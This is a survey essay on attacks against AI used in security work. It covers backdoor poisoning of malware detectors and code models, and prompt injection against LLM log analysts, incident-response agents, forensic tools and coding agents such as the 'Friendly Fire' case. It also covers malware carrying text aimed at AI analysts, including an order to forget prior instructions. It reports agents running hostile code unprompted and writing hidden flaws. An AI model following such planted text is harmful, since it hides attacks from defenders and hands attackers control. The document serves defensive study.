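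Other recent attacks target features that seem less superficial than text. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) adds entries to a program's list of the system functions it will use. *PhantomCall* (2026) changes the graph of which functions call which others. *Tarallo* (2025) attacks detectors that watch how a program behaves when it runs, so researchers can attack behavioural detectors as well as static ones.

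However, an attack that evades one model may not evade a whole product. Security products often combine a trained model with rules that match known malware and checks on what a program does when it runs. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (2025) points out that earlier research had not considered how one layer affects the next. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* describes a growing gap between academic research and industrial practice. Evasion rates for a single model therefore probably overstate how often the malware would get past a layered product. The Cylance case is stronger evidence because the researchers attacked a product on the market, but it is seven years old.

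### A backdoor in crowdsourced malware samples

An attacker can also create a weakness in a detector instead of searching for one. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) showed how to do this without controlling the training data's labels.

Antivirus companies train their detectors on tens or hundreds of millions of files, many of them from platforms where anyone can upload a file. These platforms label each file by running several antivirus engines on it. The attacker takes harmless programs, gives them all the same watermark, and uploads them. The watermark is a particular combination of features, such as an unusual file size or number of sections. The engines correctly label the programs as harmless.

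A company trains its detector on harmless files that carry the attacker's watermark, and the detector learns to associate the watermark with harmless software. The attacker then adds the same watermark to malware. To choose the watermark, Severi and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions and picked features with a lot of influence.

They tested the attack on EMBER, with 600,000 training files. The results in the table are for a detector built from decision trees. The table includes only malware that the detector caught before the attack, so each figure would have been 100% without poisoning.

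| What the attacker can do | Share of training files poisoned | Watermarked malware still caught |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the model and can set any feature | 1% | Under 3% |
| Knows the model but can change only 17 features | 1% | 56% to 59% |
| The same, with a watermark that resembles ordinary software | 1% | 83% |
| The same, but has only a substitute model and a fifth of the training data | 1% | About 89% |
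| The same as in the row above | 4% | About 60% |

The result in the first row is the most dramatic but the least realistic. Most of EMBER's features are scrambled summaries of a file's contents, which an attacker can't easily set to a chosen value. The researchers' tool for editing real Windows programs could reliably control only 17 features. The attack still worked, but it needed either a more conspicuous watermark or more poisoned files.

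They also tested whether the edited programs still ran as before. Watermarked harmless programs always kept their harmless label. Only 61% to 66% of the watermarked malware kept its malicious function, and some files could not be watermarked. An attacker could avoid much of this loss by writing malware to suit the watermark.

Poisoning changed the detector's accuracy on ordinary files by less than 0.1% on average, so a company that tested it on its usual files would have had little reason to suspect anything.

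Poisoning a commercial detector would probably be harder. Poisoning 1% of EMBER's training set takes 6,000 files, but the same share of a 100-million-file collection would be a million. The experiment does not show whether a smaller share would be enough in such a large collection. The attacker must also know which features the detector uses, and companies can mix the uploaded files with files they have checked themselves. EMBER dates from 2018, and the researchers did not poison a product in use. The attack also worked on other file types. Poisoning 1.5% of a set of PDF files reduced detection of watermarked malicious PDFs to 21% on average.

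### Poisoned code and vulnerability datasets

Code datasets also draw on material that anyone can publish. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes how an attacker could upload poisoned code to a public repository and boost its visibility until model developers collect it. This seems feasible, since criminals have already used dozens of accounts to star fake exploits on GitHub. An attacker who published a complete poisoned dataset could control the share of bad examples, but developers are unlikely to use a dataset from a source they don't trust.

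*Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) describes CodePoisoner, which plants backdoors in models for tasks such as finding defects and repairing code. Its triggers include renamed variables and dead code, edits that researchers also use in evasion attacks.

An odd variable name may attract attention if it appears in hundreds of training examples, but a backdoor can instead use an ordinary way of writing code as its trigger. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) explains that such triggers are hard to distinguish from legitimate variation, because programmers write the same logic in many ways. However, these triggers would be less secret, since a programmer might set one off by accident.

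Models that write code, including repairs, can be poisoned without any trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) uses datasets of only bad examples for this kind of poisoning, whereas its backdoor datasets pair good and bad examples so that the model learns to write insecure code only when the trigger is present. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) found that widely used methods of detecting poisoned data had significant limitations when there was no trigger, because they rely on one being present.

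The datasets in the 2026 study come from an earlier attack called CodeBreaker, which disguises the insecure code in its poisoned examples so that flaw detectors miss it. A developer who used such a detector to clean the training data could therefore leave the poisoned examples in and train on them.

Attackers may also be able to exploit how vulnerability datasets are labelled. BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul label the pre-patch version of every function that a security patch changes as vulnerable. Someone who added unrelated edits to a patch could thus get harmless functions labelled as vulnerable without access to the dataset. This is an inference from the labelling rule, not a known attack, but honest developers already cause such errors. Risse and colleagues traced many of the false labels in their sample to unrelated or merely structural changes in patches. About half of the "vulnerable"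 labels in that sample were wrong, so a few deliberate errors would be hard to notice.

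## Laboratory attacks on language models used as security analysts

An attacker can use a file to fool a trained malware detector, but not to give it instructions. Language models follow instructions in ordinary text, so an attacker can try to fool them or instruct them. AI analysts are especially exposed because the evidence they have to examine includes text that attackers may have written, such as web addresses in logs, comments in code and bug reports.

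The model receives the evidence and its owner's instructions in one prompt, as a single sequence of short pieces of text called tokens. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, trace the weakness to attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of a prompt:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For each token, the model compares a list of numbers called a query (Q) with the keys (K) of other tokens. Closer matches get more weight, and the result is a weighted average of the tokens' values (V). The length of each key, d, is used only to keep the scores in a manageable range. Nothing in the formula records who wrote a token. Developers can train a model to put its owner's instructions first and to treat marked passages as data. This often works, but training doesn't guarantee that the model will always do so.

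### From a log entry to a wrong label

Suppose an attacker is testing the remote-access gateway from the first section, and the gateway logs every request it receives. In this harmless mock log entry, bracketed descriptions replace the text an attacker would write.

| Part of the entry | Content | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 | The gateway |
| Page requested | [A malformed request that tries to run a command] | The attacker |
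| Browser name | [A note that claims to come from the security team and calls the request an approved test] | The attacker |
| Result | Request accepted | The gateway |

A browser normally fills in its own name, but the sender can put any text there. The gateway stores the entry, and a detection rule raises an alert because the request looks like an attack. Software then copies the entry into a prompt for a language model, which must label it "malicious" or "benign". A genuine approval would justify dismissing the alert, and the model may treat the fake one the same way. If the model answers "benign", the triage system closes the alert and nobody checks whether the command ran.

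A careful human analyst would draw the opposite conclusion, because a security team has no reason to write its notes in a visitor's browser name. The model could do the same if the prompt includes the name of each field. The attack works when the model gives more weight to what the note says than to where it came from.

### Four kinds of planted text

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this kind of attack on GPT-4o mini with artificial logs. They ran all 48 combinations of four kinds of planted text, three tasks and four levels of defence. In each combination, the model examined 200 log entries, 120 of which were malicious and carried planted text.

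The planted text took one of four forms. The first was a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions, and the second was a false claim of authority, like the mock note. The third imitated the system's own formatting, with a fake end to the log entry followed by a verdict. The fourth was a plain-text order with a prefix that made it look encoded. The table shows how often each form succeeded when the system had no defence.

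| Planted text | Attack labelled benign | Misleading summary | Advice to take no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated formatting | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order made to look encoded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The study reports no run without planted text, but the last row is a rough substitute for one. GPT-4o mini missed none of the attacks there, so a weak model's ordinary errors probably don't fully explain the high rates elsewhere.

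Summaries were the easiest target because a summary can mislead without stating anything false, by leaving out the attack or making it sound routine. Pandey and Bhujang found that imitated formatting almost never produced an explicit "benign" verdict in a summary, so a monitor that searched for that word would miss nearly all the successes. However, their own example of a success includes the statement that the entry "has been classified as benign", so they may have undercounted explicit verdicts.

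They also tried three simple defences. The first marked every field as untrusted data. The second did this and also deleted suspicious phrases before the model saw them. The third marked the fields and limited the model's output to a few fixed answers. The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with the first, 13.2% with the second and 11.8% with the third. But these averages include the two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, and an attacker would choose the most effective kind for the task. The next table shows that kind's success rate in each case.

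| Defence | Attack labelled benign | Misleading summary | Advice to take no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Fields marked, suspicious phrases deleted | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Fields marked, answers limited | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Marking the fields provided most of the protection for labels but little for summaries. Limiting the answers was the best defence on average, but it raised the success rate of false claims of authority at changing labels from 15% to 33%. That gap is too large to be chance with 120 attacks in each group. Limiting the answers can't stop the model from processing the false claim, and forcing it to choose between a few answers may have tipped doubtful cases towards "benign".

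GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and these percentages may not hold for current models or for real logs. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, which predicted that blunt orders would change 92% of labels, but the actual figure was zero.

#### How many entries the model sees

AI analysts usually receive only part of a log. Many systems use retrieval, which searches the log for the entries most relevant to the question and puts only those in the prompt. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models with this method. The planted text was again in the browser name, and in the published examples of success, the summary told staff to report the incident to the attacker's email address. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%), but the success rate varied widely.

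| Entries in the log | One planted entry | Several planted entries | One planted entry worded like a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

In two of the cells with 0%, the search never selected the planted entry, so these results don't measure the models' resistance. In the other two, the models received the planted text every time and never followed it. Adding more entries therefore seems to make the search less likely to select the planted entry and the model less likely to follow it. But an attacker can expect small batches in practice, because analysts narrow their searches to the most suspicious events and small companies record few events on some nights.

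Average attack success rates ranged from 2.4% against Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% against Qwen 2.5 7B. A low rate may only mean that a model follows instructions poorly, including the attacker's. The prompt didn't warn the models about instructions in the logs, so a better-designed system using the same models might resist the attacks better.

### Wrong actions on planted evidence

Incident-response agents can label events, but they can also disconnect a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. These actions may stop an attack, but they will immediately interrupt normal work if the agent picks the wrong target. An attacker could try to cause such an interruption through inflation, by planting evidence against a machine that the organisation needs.

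In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four models in a simulated attack that began with a phishing email and ended with an attempt to steal data. Each model played 40 episodes, with 15 steps in each to examine logs, alerts and emails and to act while the attack continued.

| Model | Episodes with any containment action | Episodes with a wrong one | Average step of first action | Actions preceded by a check of trusted evidence |
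|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong action in 72% of the episodes in which it acted at all, about the same as DeepSeek (70%) and Gemini (77%). Its lower total of wrong actions comes mainly from the 15 episodes in which it never tried to contain the attack. Barnes is therefore generous in describing it as partly calibrated because it waited longer and made fewer wrong moves.

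These errors cannot all be attributed to the attacker. Every scenario contained planted instructions, so there was no comparison group without them to show how often the models would have hit the wrong target anyway. A narrower measure counts only the episodes in which an agent's action named a domain or machine that appeared solely in planted text. This happened in 0% to 7% of episodes with crude orders, depending on the model, and in 15% to 25% with text written in the language of security work. Even this measure may overstate the attacker's influence, because blocking a domain that an attacker has mentioned is sometimes correct.

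### Security agents that run hostile commands

An attacker who manipulates an agent that can run commands can gain more than a wrong label or a disconnected machine. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning demonstrated this on Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source agent that tests websites for flaws. The attacker runs a website and waits for the agent to examine it. The site's response contains a command presented as evidence of a vulnerability. Because the agent's task is to confirm vulnerabilities, it tries to run the command, which would give the attacker control of the tester's computer.

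The researchers tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. They also report a 100% success rate, but this means only that every version worked at least once. Plain commands always worked, while commands hidden in comments worked seven times out of ten. A successful attack took about 20 seconds on average.

The attacks succeeded even though CAI already labelled material from websites as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label may even have made the text look more trustworthy, but they do not report testing the attacks without it.

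The researchers then added four layers of defence. The agent worked inside an isolated container, a filter searched web responses for signs of injection, another check stopped the agent from saving suspicious scripts, and a final set of checks examined its inputs and commands. None of the 140 attempts succeeded against the new version, and the checks added only 12.3 milliseconds of delay.

The paper calls this "complete mitigation", but the result covers only the 14 attacks that the researchers already knew. One filter detects a phrase that appears in several of them, and an attacker could use different words. Mayoral-Vilches works for the company that develops CAI, so the product's maker ran this test. The paper also says that the protection is fragile and that new model abilities could create new ways around it. Tests in which attackers adapt to a defence give a much better idea of its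 strength.

#### Friendly Fire

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that two of the most widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had a similar weakness. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes their attack, "Friendly Fire". Both agents were in a mode in which an AI classifier approves commands that seem safe and asks a person only about the rest.

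The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files. A note in the documentation recommended running a script as a routine security check, but the script launched a hidden hostile program. Another file made the program look like the compiled version of something harmless. The researchers then asked each agent to test the library's security. The agents found the note, inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it on the host machine without asking anyone.

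The note only described the script as useful for the user's task and gave the agent no orders, which is probably why it got through. Claude Code had stopped a cruder injection in a real library, whose maintainer had planted an instruction to delete code.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified that the added files did not belong to geopy, and Opus 4.8 found that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway.

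The demonstration has limits. The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but published no success rate. The Hacker News (2026) notes that users had to switch on the automatic mode, that no sandbox separated the agent's commands from the machine, and that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind. It also describes a related attack in which the security company Tenet planted a fake report in an error tracker and hijacked coding agents 85% of the time.

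#### What the vendors answered

AI Now told both companies about Friendly Fire, although attacks like it fall outside their rules for reporting security flaws. Neither company had replied to ITPro's request for comment by the time it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*.

Anthropic addressed the general problem a month later, when it made the automatic mode the default for most paid plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) summarises its evidence. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic also argued that manual approval is worse. When 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among many ordinary ones, only 13.6% refused it, while the automatic mode would have blocked 89% of these dangerous actions.

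The human result is a strong argument against relying on people to approve every step, and AI Now agrees that tired reviewers offer little protection. The zero result is less reassuring because it covers a fixed set of 72 scenarios. Less than three weeks later, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a different attack that worked on Opus 5 in three or four of every five runs, according to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

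The AI Now Institute advises against using AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure because it believes that no change to the models can remove the flaw. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees about the models but disagrees with the advice. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames the arrangement in which one agent reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to restrain it.

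Mahammadli's view fits the evidence better. Friendly Fire worked because the reviewing agent could run programs on a machine worth attacking. If it had only been able to read files, the planted note might still have led it to write a falsely reassuring report, but the hostile program would not have run. An owner can stop an agent from running programs without waiting for a better model, although some tests for flaws require running the code.

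### Forensic tools that read a compromised machine

After a break-in, investigators use forensic tools to collect files and settings from the affected machines. An attacker who has controlled one of those machines can leave text for an AI investigator to find. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima tested this on a language model connected to Velociraptor, a widely used forensic tool.

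He planted text in the settings of a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts at set times. Velociraptor returns its findings in JSON, a format that separates pieces of data with brackets and labels. The planted text imitated the end of one item and the start of the next, so that the model would treat the attacker's words as something outside the data. This resembles the imitated formatting in the log study.

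Nakajima demonstrated attacks that made the agent report that it had found no threat, flag a legitimate Microsoft task as malicious for invented reasons, and use Velociraptor's own capabilities to run the attacker's program and reach other machines. He measured success only for hiding the threat, with 50 trials for each model and each phrasing of the investigator's request.

| Investigator's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
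|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with a fixed JSON answer | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The wording of the investigator's request mattered as much as the choice of model. Qwen3-235B never hid the threat under the detailed request and almost always hid it under the other requests. Nakajima attributes the detailed request's better results to its fixed answer format and rounds its failure rate to about 0% for all models, although gpt-oss-120B failed in six of 50 trials.

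The format may have contributed less than he claims. The detailed request also listed the investigation steps and told the model to look for signs of persistence. Its sample answer already had "suspicious" set to true, with plausible reasons, which may have made the models more likely to report a threat. Without results from a clean machine, it is unclear whether they would have raised an alarm there too. In the log study, limiting the answers made one attack on labels more successful, so a fixed format is not a dependable defence by itself.

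Permissions had a more predictable effect. Velociraptor's "investigator" role can collect evidence but can't run arbitrary commands. According to Nakajima, the role prevents the takeover but not the hidden threat or the false accusation, because those need only the ability to read and report.

### Repairs that fix one flaw and add another

An attacker can submit a bug report that describes a real bug but also includes a request that leads a repair agent to write a second, hidden flaw. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) notes that the usual benchmarks for repair agents check whether a patch works but not whether it is secure. A project that accepts any patch that passes its tests can miss the hidden flaw for the same reason.

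Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, built a system that rewrites genuine bug reports. It keeps the bug's description and adds false error messages and requirements. These lead the agent to write code that runs only when the program receives a particular input. The project's tests never supply that input, so they pass.

The researchers tried this on 12 combinations of repair agent and language model. Depending on the combination, 71% to 91% of the patches that fixed the original bug and passed the tests contained the planted flaw. The researchers' handwritten inputs triggered the flaw in 10% to 73% of these passing patches, but other inputs might have triggered it in more.

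The 91% figure comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which correctly repaired only 11% of the bugs, so the figure is based on about 33 patches. Claude Sonnet 4 in the agent SWE-agent is a more useful example. It repaired 45% of the bugs, and 87% of those patches contained the flaw. An attacker who filed 100 such reports could expect about 39 patches that looked correct but contained the flaw.

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, repeated the idea with 750 planted reports, made from 150 bugs and five types of flaw. They used the same reports against every model. GPT-5 Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and a DeepSeek model produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the flaw for 48.5% to 54.0% of the reports. Of the patches that passed the tests, 74% to 83% contained the flaw, close to the earlier result.

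This experiment favours the attacker in two ways. The researchers kept only reports that had made a practice agent insert the planted code, though a real attacker could do the same. More seriously, the flaws depend on environment variables, which are settings on the computer that runs the program. An attacker who can change those settings often already has considerable access, so many of the planted flaws would be of limited use to him.

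These attacks also differ from the others in that a repair agent is supposed to do what the bug report asks, so better separation of data from instructions would not solve the problem. The agent has to judge whether a requested feature is dangerous, which is hard even with all the evidence. When Trad and colleagues gave other language models the report, the patch and the results of a code scanner, the best model classified 75.8% of cases correctly. In 359 of the misses they analysed, the judging model mistook the planted code for an ordinary bug fix or feature.

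Both experiments assume a project that merges patches automatically or reviews them carelessly. A careful maintainer might ask why a bug fix needs a new way to run commands, but a maintainer with thousands of AI-found flaws to fix has less time for such questions.

### How models and permissions change the outcome

Most of these experiments used different tasks and attacks, so their success rates are a poor basis for comparing models. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) provides a better comparison because it tested eight models with the same 32 planted texts. The models read logs from cloud computing services to find out why something had failed. Each planted text looked like official advice on fixing the problem and contained a harmful command. Shah's software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

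Each model analysed every text five times with permission to fix problems and five times with instructions only to report its findings. Shah also tested the models on ten harmless logs to measure how often they would issue dangerous commands without an attacker.

| Model | Planted command, fixes allowed | Planted command, told only to report | Any dangerous command, fixes allowed | Any dangerous command, harmless logs, fixes allowed |
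|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Results varied greatly between models, and the first column shows only part of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with planted text and in none with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with planted text. Llama 3.3 issued them in almost half the trials with harmless logs, so it is risky even without an attacker.

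Telling the models only to report made the attack fail almost every time against seven of the eight. This precaution is easy to add, but it is just another sentence in the prompt, and a better attack might override it. Removing the tool that runs commands is safer, because the model then can't run them, whatever the log contains.

Commercial filters meant to detect planted instructions missed nearly all of Shah's texts, and he reported the failure to Google and Microsoft. Google replied that such failures were "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Vendors' bug bounty rules may therefore give researchers little reason to look for such failures.

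#### Wrong label, wrong action or hijack

The experiments fit the theory that an attacker's gain depends mainly on the agent's permissions.

| What the agent can do | Worst result of planted text | How the defender might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Read and report | Wrong label: a real attack looks harmless | Another tool or a person examines the same event |
| Disconnect machines and block accounts | Wrong action: a needed service stops | Users complain, usually quickly |
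| Write code that others install | A patch with a hidden flaw | A reviewer questions the change, or someone exploits it |
| Run any command | Hijack: the attacker gains the agent's access | Monitoring outside the agent detects the commands |

A wrong label is the least dramatic result but the hardest to prevent, because every AI analyst has to read evidence and report on it. Someone may still see the alert if the label only changes its place in a queue, but a wrong label can be enough for the attacker when "benign" closes the alert automatically. Malware authors have already tried to get a "benign" label by putting instructions for AI analysts in their files.

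A low success rate may not protect a defender if the attacker can keep trying. At Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 8.8% per attempt, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, but the attacker can vary the wording. However, Opus 4.6 recognised the planted text in 80% of trials. If the system alerts a person and stops the agent the first time this happens, most attackers won't get ten attempts.

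## Malware written to mislead AI analysts

Malware authors have been planting text meant to mislead AI analysts in their programs since at least 2025. Security companies have described three cases in detail, but no discoverer named a defender's product that the text had misled. Each malware author tried to stop the analysis in a different way.

When software extracts the readable parts of a suspicious file for analysis, the text enters the model's prompt much as a planted log entry does. Malware authors usually scramble their code so that analysts can't read it, but they have to leave this text readable for the model. The text normally has no effect when the program runs.

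### An order to call the file clean

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program, which its author named Skynet. The program contained text ordering an AI analyst to forget all earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply with a set phrase meaning that the file contained no malware. In the log experiment by Pandey and Bhujang, direct orders like this never caused an attack to be labelled benign.

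The rest of the program looked unfinished. It checked for signs that it was running on an analyst's virtual machine, tried to read a private key used for remote logins, and set up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. But it only printed the data it collected, without sending it anywhere. Check Point Research thought it might be a test or a component of something larger. The company does not know who wrote it and could only guess at the motive, which might have been a practical purpose, curiosity or a personal statement. A Check Point manager told The Stack, a technology news site, that the program was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication".

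The researchers gave the program to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued with the analysis. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way* says the AI system reported that "the binary attempts a prompt injection attack". The Stack adds that GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar returned the clean phrase when someone pasted the text directly into them, but that the text failed in more realistic settings. The pasted test is weak evidence about security tools, because chatbots are designed to follow instructions from their users.

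### Fake errors in a working backdoor

The program SentinelLABS calls macOS.Gaslight was finished malware. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and the researchers noticed it in early June because of an update to XProtect, the malware protection built into Macs. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) found 38 fake system messages in it, totalling about 3.5 kilobytes of text.

The author formatted the messages to look like output from the software that runs an AI analyst. Some were error messages about an expired access token, a lack of memory or disk space, or repeated failed operations. Others were false warnings about injection flaws, which might make a cautious model stop. None contained a request for a clean verdict. SentinelLABS believes the aim was to make the AI abandon its analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

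This approach suits attacks on agents, which work in many steps and use error messages to choose the next one. Stopping is often the right response to a real out-of-memory error. The software around the model can detect whether memory has run out, but the model has only the text in its prompt and may treat the attacker's message as real.

The program could copy the history of typed commands, the file in which a Mac stores its passwords, and data from four web browsers. It also let an operator run commands on the machine through the messaging service Telegram. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea. Part of the evidence is that Apple's detection rule for the program belongs to a family of rules that the company had already associated with North Korean activity. The attribution is reasoned, but it depends partly on how Apple groups its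 rules.

SentinelLABS does not report that the fake messages fooled any AI tool. It says none of VirusTotal's static engines had detected the file by 23 June, a month after the upload. This is poor evidence that the messages worked, because conventional engines look for known patterns and don't follow instructions. They probably missed the file because it was new. By the time Moonlock published *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis*, 29 security vendors were detecting a sample, according to Moonlock's screenshot.

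### A request that the model should refuse

In August 2026, the security company ESET announced a technique it named GuardBreaker, and published a longer account in September. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a fake request for help building a nuclear weapon. AI developers train their models to decline such requests, and ESET thinks the attackers wanted an AI scanner to refuse to analyse the file before reaching the malicious code.

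The script's real purpose was to install MATCHBOIL, a program that downloads further malware. ESET attributes the attack to UAC-0099, a group it calls Russia-aligned, and only this group uses MATCHBOIL. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, calls the attackers "Russian state hackers". Markovic also notes that UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy organisations and has passed targets to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. These links make state involvement plausible, but "Russia-aligned" is the safer description.

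ESET does not name any scanner that the comment stopped, but it infers that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. This seems likely, because the group also checked whether well-known analysis tools were running in other recent attacks.

Other attackers had tried to make AI systems refuse to analyse malware before GuardBreaker. The leaked code of the Shai-Hulud malware included a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it, according to SentinelLABS. In June, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) described a similar block of text at the top of a malicious file. The post warned that weak systems might refuse the file or classify it too early, but said that conventional pattern matching and behavioural rules would still work.

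ESET also describes malicious Python packages whose authors seem to have tried more than one method in one campaign. The security company Socket found fake system instructions and text meant to trigger a model's safety policies, while StepSecurity found an instruction to report the package as clean. Another author repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times at the start of a JavaScript file. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the author apparently hoped to use up that limit before the model reached the malicious code.

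### Why a missing verdict must not count as clean

These malware writers all wanted to make a dangerous file look harmless, or at least to keep a tool from identifying it as dangerous, but the defender's software receives something different in each case.

| Aim of the planted text | What the model does if it works | What the software receives | How the defender could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a clean verdict (Skynet) | Reports that the file is harmless | A normal answer that is wrong | Another tool or a person examines the file |
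| Fake a broken session (macOS.Gaslight) | Stops early or gives up | An error or an unfinished report | The software's own records show no such failure |
| Trigger a refusal (GuardBreaker) | Declines to continue | A refusal or a blocked response | The answer contains no verdict |

Preventing an answer with a fake error or a forbidden request may be easier than getting a clean verdict, which requires making the model state something false. GuardBreaker relies on a safety measure that developers train into their models, so a model that is more careful about dangerous requests could be more vulnerable to it.

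When the model refuses to analyse a file or returns an error, whether this helps the attacker depends on how the scanner's developers wrote its rule. If the scanner blocks only files the model calls "malicious", the file gets through. If it instead requires a complete "benign" verdict before admitting a file, the file stays out until another tool or a person has examined it.

Suppose a company's email system scans 1,000 attachments a day, of which 20 are malicious. Planted text stops the model from judging seven of the 20. The model also refuses or fails on 20 harmless attachments for ordinary reasons. Under the lax rule, seven malicious files reach employees without a verdict. Under the strict rule, someone has to check 27 files. Seven of those (26%) are malicious, about 13 times the 2% rate among all attachments.

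The numbers are invented, but models do fail even without an attack. Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of language models and reasoning settings on security work. In *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, Bianco (2026) reports that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. Bianco also warns that a very capable model may fail to format its output properly. A scanner therefore needs a rule for missing verdicts even if nobody is trying to cause them.

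An attacker could exploit the strict rule by sending many files that trigger refusals, which would fill the reviewers' queue and delay their work on other files. Holding a suspicious attachment mostly inconveniences its recipient, but investigating a break-in is more urgent. Bianco points out that passing refusals to a person takes time, which the attacker may use to finish the attack. He wants security teams, rather than AI providers, to control the limits on the models they use and to be able to lift some of them temporarily. That could defeat GuardBreaker, but it wouldn't stop fake errors or false clean verdicts.

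The rule for missing verdicts can't catch a false clean verdict either, because the software still receives a verdict. Skynet's method is therefore potentially the most useful of the three to an attacker, even though its author carried it out badly.

### Talos's collection of samples

Talos has published the broadest survey so far of malware with embedded natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis, a category it calls "A3: AI-Analysis Evasion". *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 distinct samples in four malware families, collected from January 2025 to July 2026.

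*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the toolkit Talos uses to find samples by searching information about files, without downloading or running them. CAIRN uses up to 24 filters. One looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems, and others look for evidence such as the web addresses of AI providers. The toolkit then sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier shows only that a file contains something related to AI, the middle tier adds signs of how the malware's author uses AI or tries to evade it, and the top tier identifies a known malware family.

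The earliest family in the survey is FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI models, describes the file as a prime number generator that needs no analysis. The script contains no code for generating prime numbers, so a model could detect the lie by comparing the comment with the code. Fetterman calls FRUITSHELL the first malware of this type, which would make it older than the sample Check Point found.

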